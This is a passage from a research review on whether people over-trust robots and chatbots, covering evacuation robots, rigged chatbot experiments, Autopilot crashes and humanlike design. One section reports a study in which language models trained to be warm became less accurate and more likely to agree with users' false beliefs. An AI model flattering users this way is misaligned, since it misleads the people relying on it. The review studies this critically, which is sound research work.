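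| Earlier mistake? | Crowd going the other way? | Followed a robot that led | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 3% |

These people hardly deferred to the robot blindly. When a crowd went in the other direction, more than half of them didn't follow the robot leading the way, even if it had made no mistakes. If it had made a mistake, nearly nine in ten didn't follow it.

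Wagner's group again found that almost everyone followed when the robots were real. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation*, the researchers set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. In one condition of *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a robot led each person to a desk and, four minutes into a reading task, gestured for them to leave. Twelve of the 14 followed it. But the robot was leading them to a real exit, so their compliance is not evidence of over-trust.

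Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, says that attempts to confirm the simulations with physical robots have had mixed results. Neither method reproduces the conditions of a real fire well. People at a computer are in no danger and may deliberate more than they would in a burning building. People in a laboratory know they are in a study, and ethics boards will not let researchers put them in real danger. On a campus, people also soon learn that the emergency is fake.

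Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, because people can be slow to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. He would deploy such robots only if their developers had shown that they do no harm. If a robot knows the safest way out, the 95% who follow it are being sensible, because ignoring it would be dangerous.

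### Strangers at the door and advice to kill

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested trust outside the laboratory, where people feel less pressure to obey an experimenter. They put a small wheeled robot outside two locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week before. Three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in (19%), compared with 10 of 14 groups (71%). When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in (76%).

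Booth and colleagues count every time people let the robot in as over-trust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk. One of their most striking results doesn't fit this definition. Of the eight individuals and seven groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. If they really thought it might be a bomb, they did not over-trust it in this sense. They may have been curious or polite, or may have thought of the danger only when an interviewer asked about their concerns.

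People are also careless about letting strangers through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 report in which undercover agents tried 75 times to follow employees into restricted areas of airports and succeeded 71 times. The settings are very different, but the comparison provides no evidence that people are more gullible about robots than about strangers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a machine changed people's minds. In a simulation, participants had to identify targets as enemy fighters or civilians and decide whether to kill them. After they gave a first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. Their first answers show that they had not simply agreed with the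 robot from the start.

Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was random. Suppose a participant is right about 70% of the images and believes the robot is right about 80%. If their errors are independent, she should expect the robot to be right in about 63% of their disagreements, so she should switch every time. But if the advice is random, switching every time lowers her accuracy from 70% to 50%. Her reasoning is sound, but it starts from a belief about the robot's reliability for which she has little evidence. This is over-trust in the sense used here, although people might reasonably assume that nobody would give them random advice.

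### Wrong answers from chatbots

Chatbots make it easy to defer to them, because they can answer almost any question in seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast this with offloading, as when someone decides to use a calculator for one step of a problem she is still thinking about.

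In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people attempted seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

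In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 46% of the problems right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. A better measure is how much the chatbot changed the number of right answers. Accuracy fell by about 14 points across all the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, but people consulted it on only 53% of these. If it made no difference to the rest, consulting it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 problems. That is a large effect, but only a third of what the 80% figure suggests. By the same method,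 consulting an accurate chatbot led to about 46 more right answers per 100.

Deferring to the chatbot was a reasonable policy overall, even though it was wrong half the time. People with access averaged about 51% correct across the two kinds of problem, five percentage points better than people working alone. On these figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Most people presumably also expected it to be right much more than half the time, since they didn't know that the researchers had rigged its answers.

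More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they couldn't tell when it had misled them.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would do better if they had more reason to think. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers. So some of the over-reliance was avoidable, though even these participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

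Low effort probably explains part of this, but the experiment can't show how much because it combined pay with feedback. The money gave people a reason to try harder, while the feedback showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. Giving one group only the pay and another only the feedback would have separated the two effects.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, as we would expect if over-trust were the cause. But they filled it in after the problems, so some may have reported trust because they had just relied on the chatbot, as participants in the smoke experiment seem to have done. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, perhaps because they were better at spotting them.

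### Drivers and Autopilot

Driver assistance is a useful test of over-trust outside the laboratory, because the danger is real and drivers aren't trying to please a researcher. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, mostly because they lacked data or were unrelated to the problem it was investigating. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot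 did too little to keep drivers engaged, and it found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

Courts have had to divide the blame for crashes between drivers and carmakers. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles. Tesla replied that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had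 marketed its driver assistance deceptively, including by calling it "Autopilot".

These findings are good evidence that some drivers over-trusted the system, but they don't show how many, because crash reports leave out the drivers who used Autopilot and stayed alert. Inattention alone doesn't prove over-trust, since people also look at their phones in cars that can't steer themselves. The regulator's conclusion about drivers' expectations and the Florida driver's testimony are more relevant than the number of crashes, although a driver facing public blame has a reason to say he trusted the car.

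Experience may not correct over-trust. Suppose a system needs the driver to prevent a crash once in every 10,000 miles on average. About 61% of drivers would cover their first 5,000 miles without needing to intervene. They could correctly conclude that the system nearly always works and still be badly wrong to stop watching, because a single failure could kill someone.

### People who trust machines too little

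Some research suggests that people can also trust machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

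The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of machines at first and are disappointed when they see them fail. This explanation fits the chatbot experiments fairly well, since people rejected many more wrong answers once they had feedback, but not the smoke experiment, where people followed the robot even after watching it fail. Perhaps they thought its mistakes on the way to a meeting had little to do with a fire, or perhaps they weren't thinking about its record at all.

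People also express plenty of distrust. In the global survey that Everett and colleagues discuss, slightly fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

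This seems to conflict with Holbrook and colleagues' findings, but the tasks were different. Their robot advised on who was an enemy, which a machine might well detect better than a person, while the military adviser recommended what was right. People may have performance trust in a machine but not moral trust. The reasons people give are also weak evidence of how much the advice influenced them, as the cross-cultural study of AI moral advisers showed.

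Ignoring a machine can do serious harm when it is better than the person using it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

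So a physician who always preferred her own diagnosis on the very hard cases would get 47 fewer diagnoses right in every 100 than if she followed the system. When only one of them was right, it would be the system about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, and 79% of the time even if their errors overlapped as little as possible. A physician who followed the system in most disagreements would look like the people who "surrendered" to the chatbot, but she would be acting sensibly unless she had specific evidence that the system was wrong.

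The study shows that it is misleading to count deference as a fault in itself. Deference looks foolish when researchers have rigged a chatbot to be wrong half the time, but wise when a system is right more than twice as often as its user. The study did not test whether physicians would take the system's advice, so it does not show that they trust machines too little.

Overall, the evidence does not show that people generally trust machines too much. They seem most likely to do so when they have little evidence of how reliable a machine is, or when it has worked so well for so long that they stop watching it. They are more likely to trust it too little after seeing it make mistakes that they would forgive in a person.

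### How to identify over-trust

To find out whether someone over-trusts a machine, researchers need to know what she believes about it as well as what she does. They also need a separate measurement for each of the other explanations.

| Why someone might follow a wrong machine | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| She overestimates its reliability | Her estimate of how often it is right, recorded before its advice and compared with the true rate |
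| She is deferring sensibly | Her accuracy without the machine, and how bad each kind of mistake would be |
| She is obeying the experimenter | Whether she follows the same instruction from a printed sign or a member of staff |
| She is saving effort | Whether she checks more when she earns money for right answers but gets no feedback |
| She already agreed with it | Her answer before the advice |
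| She saw no alternative | Whether she can say what else she could have done |

If researchers ask about trust only after someone has followed a machine, she may infer her answer from her own behaviour. But asking her beforehand how often a robot fails could make her more suspicious of it. Researchers can check for this effect by asking only a randomly chosen half of the participants beforehand and comparing how the two halves behave.

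A more direct test is to tell some participants the machine's true error rate. If people follow the machine because they overestimate it, knowing the error rate should make them follow it less. If they are obeying the experimenter or haven't noticed an alternative, knowing the rate should make much less difference. In the smoke-filled hallway experiment, researchers could tell half of the volunteers that the robot had sent one person in three to a blocked door. If those volunteers believed the figure and still followed the robot as often as the others, over-trust would be a poor explanation for their behavior.

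## Does humanlike design raise trust?

Companies give machines names, faces and friendly manners partly because they expect people to trust them more. Many critics expect the same, and it is one of their main reasons for opposing such design. If a warm voice raises people's trust in a machine without improving the machine, it will tend to produce over-trust, except in people who trusted the machine too little to begin with. Some experiments suggest that humanlike design does raise trust, but the largest recent one found no overall effect.

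In a well-known early study using a driving simulator, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley reported in 2014 that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it drove the same way without them. Two years later, Ewart de Visser and colleagues had people take advice from a computer, a humanlike avatar or a person, and made the advice worse as the task went on. People's trust fell less when the adviser seemed more human. Such resilience is useful if a mistake is a fluke, but here the advice was getting worse.

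Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, obtained a weaker result. Their participants did sums or identified emotions in photographs after seeing a partner's answers. A picture showed the partner as an AI, a person or a social robot. The partner was right 12 times in a row, then wrong 12 times, then right again. At first, people trusted the AI more than the person, at least for sums, but their trust in the AI fell further when the mistakes began. Trust in the robot was in between and did not differ significantly from trust in either. The experiment shows that people trust AIs and humans differently, but it is poor evidence that a humanlike body affects trust.

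### A friendlier chatbot and a trust game

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test, which consists of two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, mostly about everyday topics such as food. In the second, 2,400 people in six of those countries chatted with one of four versions of the chatbot.

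Some versions had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and a varying response speed, while others had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. They also differed in warmth, with some asking friendly follow-up questions and others sticking to the facts. People rated the version with all the humanlike features about 0.4 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with none.

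To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let her send any number of them to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times what she sent and decided how much to return. If she sent 60 points, for example, it received 180. If it returned half of those, she finished with 130 points, but if it kept them all, she finished with 40. She gained by sending points only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received.

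People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 people per version, the true effect is unlikely to be larger than about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. People's reported trust in the humanlike versions wasn't significantly higher either. They did send the most humanlike version more messages, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, though a chatbot that asks follow-up questions will naturally get more replies.

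This is good evidence against a large general effect, but the game made it hard for a friendly manner to raise trust. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. A chatbot with only that goal would return nothing in a one-round game, so anyone who believed the instructions should have sent nothing, however friendly it had been. The game also measures whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, whereas the usual worry about over-trust is that they will believe its wrong answers.

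Even the least humanlike version was fairly humanlike, because all four ran on the same fluent model. In the first study, 68% of people called the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, although its instructions forbade it to claim human traits. Asked what had made it seem human or not, people most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A robot emoji doesn't change most of these qualities, so the experiment compared a humanlike chatbot with a slightly more humanlike one. Comparing it with a clumsy phone menu might have revealed more.

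### Competence and warmth in chatbots

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's competence as well as its manner. For 58 of their 115 participants, the chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence separately to minimal, medium or maximal. These participants tried all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales.

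Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same increase in warmth added only 0.6. Greater warmth also made the chatbot seem more humanlike, by 1.3 points, but greater competence made no significant difference to how humanlike it seemed. So people can find a chatbot more humanlike without trusting it much more.

Participants' ratings suggest that the researchers varied the chatbot's competence and warmth by similar amounts, since perceived competence rose by 3.0 points and perceived warmth by 2.8. Trust rose by about 0.8 points for each point of perceived competence and 0.2 for each point of perceived warmth, so the size of the changes doesn't seem to explain why competence mattered more. The instructions also listed "trustworthiness" among the traits of a warm chatbot, which, if it had any effect, should have strengthened the link between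 warmth and trust.

Warmth may also raise trust partly by making a chatbot seem more competent. The warmest chatbot seemed 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, although both had the same instructions for competence. If each point of perceived competence adds 0.8 points of trust, this difference would account for about half of the 0.6-point effect on trust.

Most of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Raising competence from medium to maximal added only about 0.3 points of trust, and doing the same for warmth added almost nothing. Few companies would release a chatbot as incompetent or as cold as the worst ones in the experiment, so the results suggest that making an ordinary chatbot friendlier would hardly affect how much people trust it.

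The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21, and they reported their trust by answering a single question. They could also compare the nine chatbots, which probably made differences in competence easier to notice. Someone who uses only one chatbot and asks it about things she doesn't understand may find its warmth much easier to judge than its competence.

### A robot dog that pays attention

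*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that friendly behaviour mattered a great deal. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for ten cubes, five of which carried symbols they needed to decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which found useful cubes for half of the students and only one for the other half.

The dog was also either attentive or inattentive. An attentive dog followed the student while she searched, danced when she found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when she found a useless one. An inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't respond.

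Each student then solved nine pattern puzzles. In each puzzle, the dog walked to the answer it recommended before the student chose hers, and it was wrong on five of the nine. Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as those who had searched with a competent one. Students whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive chose them less often. The same pattern was stronger in the questionnaire on whether the dog was capable and reliable. In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent but attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was incompetent and inattentive.

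Some students explained their trust in emotional terms. One trusted the dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others sympathised with its mistakes because they made similar ones. This is an example of the over-trust that critics of humanlike design fear, although the design was doglike rather than humanlike.

The result for the puzzles is borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.035 for the overall pattern and 0.05 for the key comparison. Each group also had only 20 students, and a study with groups that small will usually miss differences of less than about 0.9 standard deviations. Finding no significant difference between the attentive incompetent dog and the competent ones therefore doesn't show that students trusted them equally.

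A more serious problem is that the attentive dog's reactions were evidence of competence. It danced at useful cubes and shook its head at useless ones, so it had to know which symbols the code needed, while an inattentive dog never showed that it knew this. One student said the dog's awareness of her "shows how sophisticated it is", which is an inference about ability as much as a response to affection. A dog that followed people and wagged its tail at random would have been a better test of attentiveness alone.

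### Why the results differ

| | What changed | Setting | Measure of trust | Effect of the friendlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Appearance and sociability | Short chat on everyday topics | Points sent in a game, and ratings | None overall |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth and competence | Chat on an assigned topic | Rating | Small, much less than that of competence |
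| Manor and colleagues | Attentiveness and competence | Search with a robot dog | Questionnaire and wrong answers followed | Large when the dog was incompetent |

Much of the disagreement could come from researchers measuring different things. Someone who trusts a chatbot to perform well but not to act morally might take its advice yet send it no points in a trust game. People who say they trust a machine also don't always rely on it.

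People's expectations probably also matter. Chatbots are usually friendly, so people learn nothing new from a little more friendliness. Few people expect a robot to follow them around and seem to share their disappointment, and several of Manor and colleagues' participants were impressed when the robot dog did. The dog also worked with the student on a task, whereas people discussing recipes with a chatbot have little reason to wonder whether they can depend on it.

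These differences don't explain everything. Manor and colleagues found that attentiveness mattered mainly when the dog was incompetent, as if it made up for the dog's failures. But Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth added about the same amount of trust whatever the chatbot's competence. Perhaps bodies and text affect trust differently, or perhaps the attentive dog seemed more able than it was.

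Results also depend on whether researchers change the design or only ask people how human a machine seems. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, did both with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot was called either "David" or "bot#156", had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a chatty or a machinelike style. None of these features significantly changed people's trust. But people who rated the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust.

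One explanation is that people who liked the chatbot rated it highly on everything, in which case seeming human would not cause trust. Another is that seeming human does cause trust, but the design hardly changed how human the chatbot seemed. The fully humanlike version scored only about 0.35 standard deviations higher on humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one. If the whole correlation were causal, this would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.35 × 0.39, or 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people per version, the experiment would fail to detect an effect of that size roughly three times in four.

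Reani and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a small effect, and the trust game doesn't rule out one nearly as large. But a correlation between seeming human and being trusted isn't good evidence for the effect either. This caution applies to *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered in text, with or without speech. According to Reani and colleagues, people who saw the system as more humanlike also judged its information more accurate. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people who could adjust a chatbot's personality saw it as more humanlike and reported greater trust, but they may have trusted it because they were in control of it.

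In Reani and colleagues' experiment, a chatty style raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.3 points out of seven, and a photograph raised them by 0.2. The name made essentially no difference. Critics of humanlike design sometimes focus on names and photographs because these are easy to see and regulate, but a rule against human names would leave the most effective feature, the chatty style, in place.

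### Believing that a machine has a mind

Humanlike design may affect trust by changing what people believe a machine can think or feel. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributing intelligence to a machine, such as the ability to reason and plan, from attributing experience, such as emotions and consciousness. This difference matters because, as Dorsch and Deroy argued, giving a machine emotions would not help its users decide when to rely on it.

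People seem to make roughly this distinction. The other 57 participants in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Participants trusted chatbots about half a point more when the chatbots seemed to understand their point of view, and also found them more competent. Chatbots that seemed to share the user's feelings came across as more humanlike, but participants didn't trust them more. Similarly, the humanlike features that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues added did not make their chatbot seem more intelligent or competent, which may be why trust didn't change.

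Descriptions of AI can also affect which mental capacities people attribute to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The companion group attributed more thought and emotion to the models than the other groups did. But they trusted the models' answers less than the tool group did, averaging 4.3 out of seven compared with 4.8.

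Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected what people did. A new group of 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. The companion video again raised the mental abilities people attributed to language models, but it didn't significantly change how often they gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% without a video.

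The machine video did have one useful effect, which was to make people more cautious about answers that contradicted themselves. Half of Theta's answers did this, for example by saying that people can dive at a site and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. Their extra caution couldn't help them much in this experiment, because Chen and colleagues had made inconsistent answers correct as often as consistent ones. In ordinary use, an answer that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong.

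Brief exposure to humanlike language doesn't always have such effects. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reported that whether a news story described AI in humanlike or computational terms made no difference to the mental abilities 529 people attributed to language models. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience. A video that argues for seeing AI as a companion is presumably more persuasive than the metaphors in a news story.

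Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, on factual questions, people who think of a chatbot as a companion are no more gullible than people who think of it as a tool. This is some evidence against the theory that people over-trust machines because they think the machines have minds. Companion language may still do harm by encouraging people to become attached to a chatbot or tell it their secrets, but neither study tested for that.

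### Differences between countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. In their first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave a chatbot an average of 4.0 out of five for how humanlike it was, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave the same chatbot 3.3. This could reflect a real difference in how people see AI, or people in some countries may simply give higher ratings.

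In the second study, Brazilians who talked to more humanlike versions of the chatbot reported more trust and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance but no added warmth had the opposite effects. The researchers suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may have made Japanese users quicker to notice inauthenticity. They also mention that Japanese Buddhists have held funerals for robot dogs, which might have suggested the opposite result. Cultural explanations like these could fit either result, so they aren't much help in predicting future ones.

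The evidence for these differences is weak. There were only about 100 people per version in each country, enough to detect fairly large effects but not small ones. The analysis also made 108 comparisons, across six outcomes, six countries and three humanlike versions. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be statistically significant by chance. The differences in trust are also based on what people said, and the researchers call these analyses exploratory.

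Another problem with the explanation for Japan is that Japanese participants did not find the most humanlike version significantly more humanlike than the least humanlike one, so it is unclear whether they were reacting to humanlikeness. They may have disliked the emojis or found the informal tone rude. To show that culture changes the effect, researchers would have to compare the countries directly and repeat the result with new participants.

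Findings from one country may still not apply everywhere. An average effect of zero could include people who trust a humanlike machine more and people who trust it less, so a company that sells the same chatbot in Brazil and Japan should test it in both. But this study alone is too little evidence for writing different rules for the two countries.

### When warmth makes the machine less accurate

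Training a language model to be warm can make it less reliable, so people may over-trust it even if they trust it no more than before. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer without changing the content. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

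The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by about 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, as does the abstract of a later version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, but the 7.4-point average is a better guide to the typical effect.

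The damage was greater when users were vulnerable or mistaken. The gap between the warm and original models rose to about 12 points when a message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models were more likely to agree with the false belief.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations but with cold, blunt replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they hadn't simply become less capable. A company that relied on such tests would probably not notice the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had similar but smaller and less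 consistent effects.

Suppose that a model is right 92% of the time and its user knows this. If she gains 1 from following a right answer and loses 9 from following a wrong one, she gains an average of 0.2 per question by following the model. If training for warmth then raises its error rate by 7.4 percentage points, she loses an average of about 0.5 per question instead. If she doesn't notice that the model has become worse, she will over-trust it even if she trusts it no more than before, and its friendlier tone gives her no reason to suspect the decline.

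Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure anyone's trust, so their results don't show that people follow the warm models' errors. All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make a model warm without losing accuracy. Warmth and honesty can conflict in people too, as when someone tells a struggling friend what he wants to hear, but many good doctors are both kind and accurate. The finding is a reason to retest a model after changing its personality, and to include sad and mistaken users in the tests.

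### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments changed only a machine's manner while measuring both how reliable it was and how reliable people thought it was. A better experiment would have people answer questions with help from a machine that was right 60% of the time for some people and 90% for others. Half of each group would get a warm machine and half a plain one. The researchers would write the answers in advance so that the warm and plain machines made the same mistakes, which would avoid the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The warm machine's reactions, unlike the robot dog's, should also give no hint about which answers were right.

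As in any good test for over-trust, the researchers would record people's own answers and their estimates of the machine's reliability before each piece of advice, and pay them for correct final answers. Suppose people expect the worse machine to be right 65% of the time when it is plain and 80% when it is warm, and the better machine 88% and 90%. This would show that warmth causes over-trust, mainly in the worse machine, and makes it harder to tell a bad machine from a good one. If warmth instead led people to follow more wrong answers without changing their estimates, over-trust would be a poor explanation. People might instead be reluctant to contradict a machine that had been nice to them.

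Such an experiment would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of warmth on the two machines. Manor and colleagues, with 20 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.25 standard deviations. Recruiting thousands of people is feasible for a chatbot study but not for one with a robot dog. With robots, it would be more practical to ask each person many questions, which makes the estimates more precise, so fewer people are needed.

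The researchers should also follow some participants for several months. People in the recent experiments spent from a few minutes to about an hour with the machines, whereas some people use companion apps every day. If trust grows from a shared history, as Safdari and other defenders of the relational view believe, a four-minute chat about food would be too short to reveal it.

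## Can design bring trust into line with reliability?

If a friendly manner affects trust as little as the largest experiments suggest, making chatbots less friendly will do little to correct over-trust. Designers have tried other remedies, such as showing how confident a machine is, citing its sources, making people think before they see its advice, and having robots admit their mistakes. A design can easily reduce over-reliance by putting people off a machine altogether, but it is harder to get them to reject more of its wrong answers without also rejecting more of its right ones.

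### Stating the machine's confidence

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches them. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

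In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

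People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so someone who judged them by their usual performance would have expected a higher score. But the choice of questions would not explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

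In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

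This is good evidence that accurate wording can calibrate trust, but the wording did not lead participants to give better answers. On multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help someone who has to answer anyway and knows even less than the model. Outside the laboratory, people could look the answer up, or decline to act if the stated confidence was too low for them to rely on the machine. The experiment therefore probably understates how useful such wording would be.

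Information about reliability can also correct under-trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a device that helped soldiers identify targets. People who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who did not.

A chatbot can also highlight the uncertain words in its answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and then answered again. One group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, another saw it with a warning to check it, a third saw advice that pointed towards an answer without stating it, and a control group saw plain advice.

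The remedies reduced over-reliance, but people generally also made less use of good advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. One likely reason is that a model's uncertainty about a word differs from its uncertainty about a fact. It may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities while its confidence in the claim is high, or give every word of a false claim a high probability.

The warning was the only remedy that made people's reliance more appropriate overall, and it did so only on the logic questions. There were just two of these, so the result may depend on which questions Bo and colleagues chose. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice, so a remedy could leave people more confident even when they had made a mistake.

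### Explanations and sources

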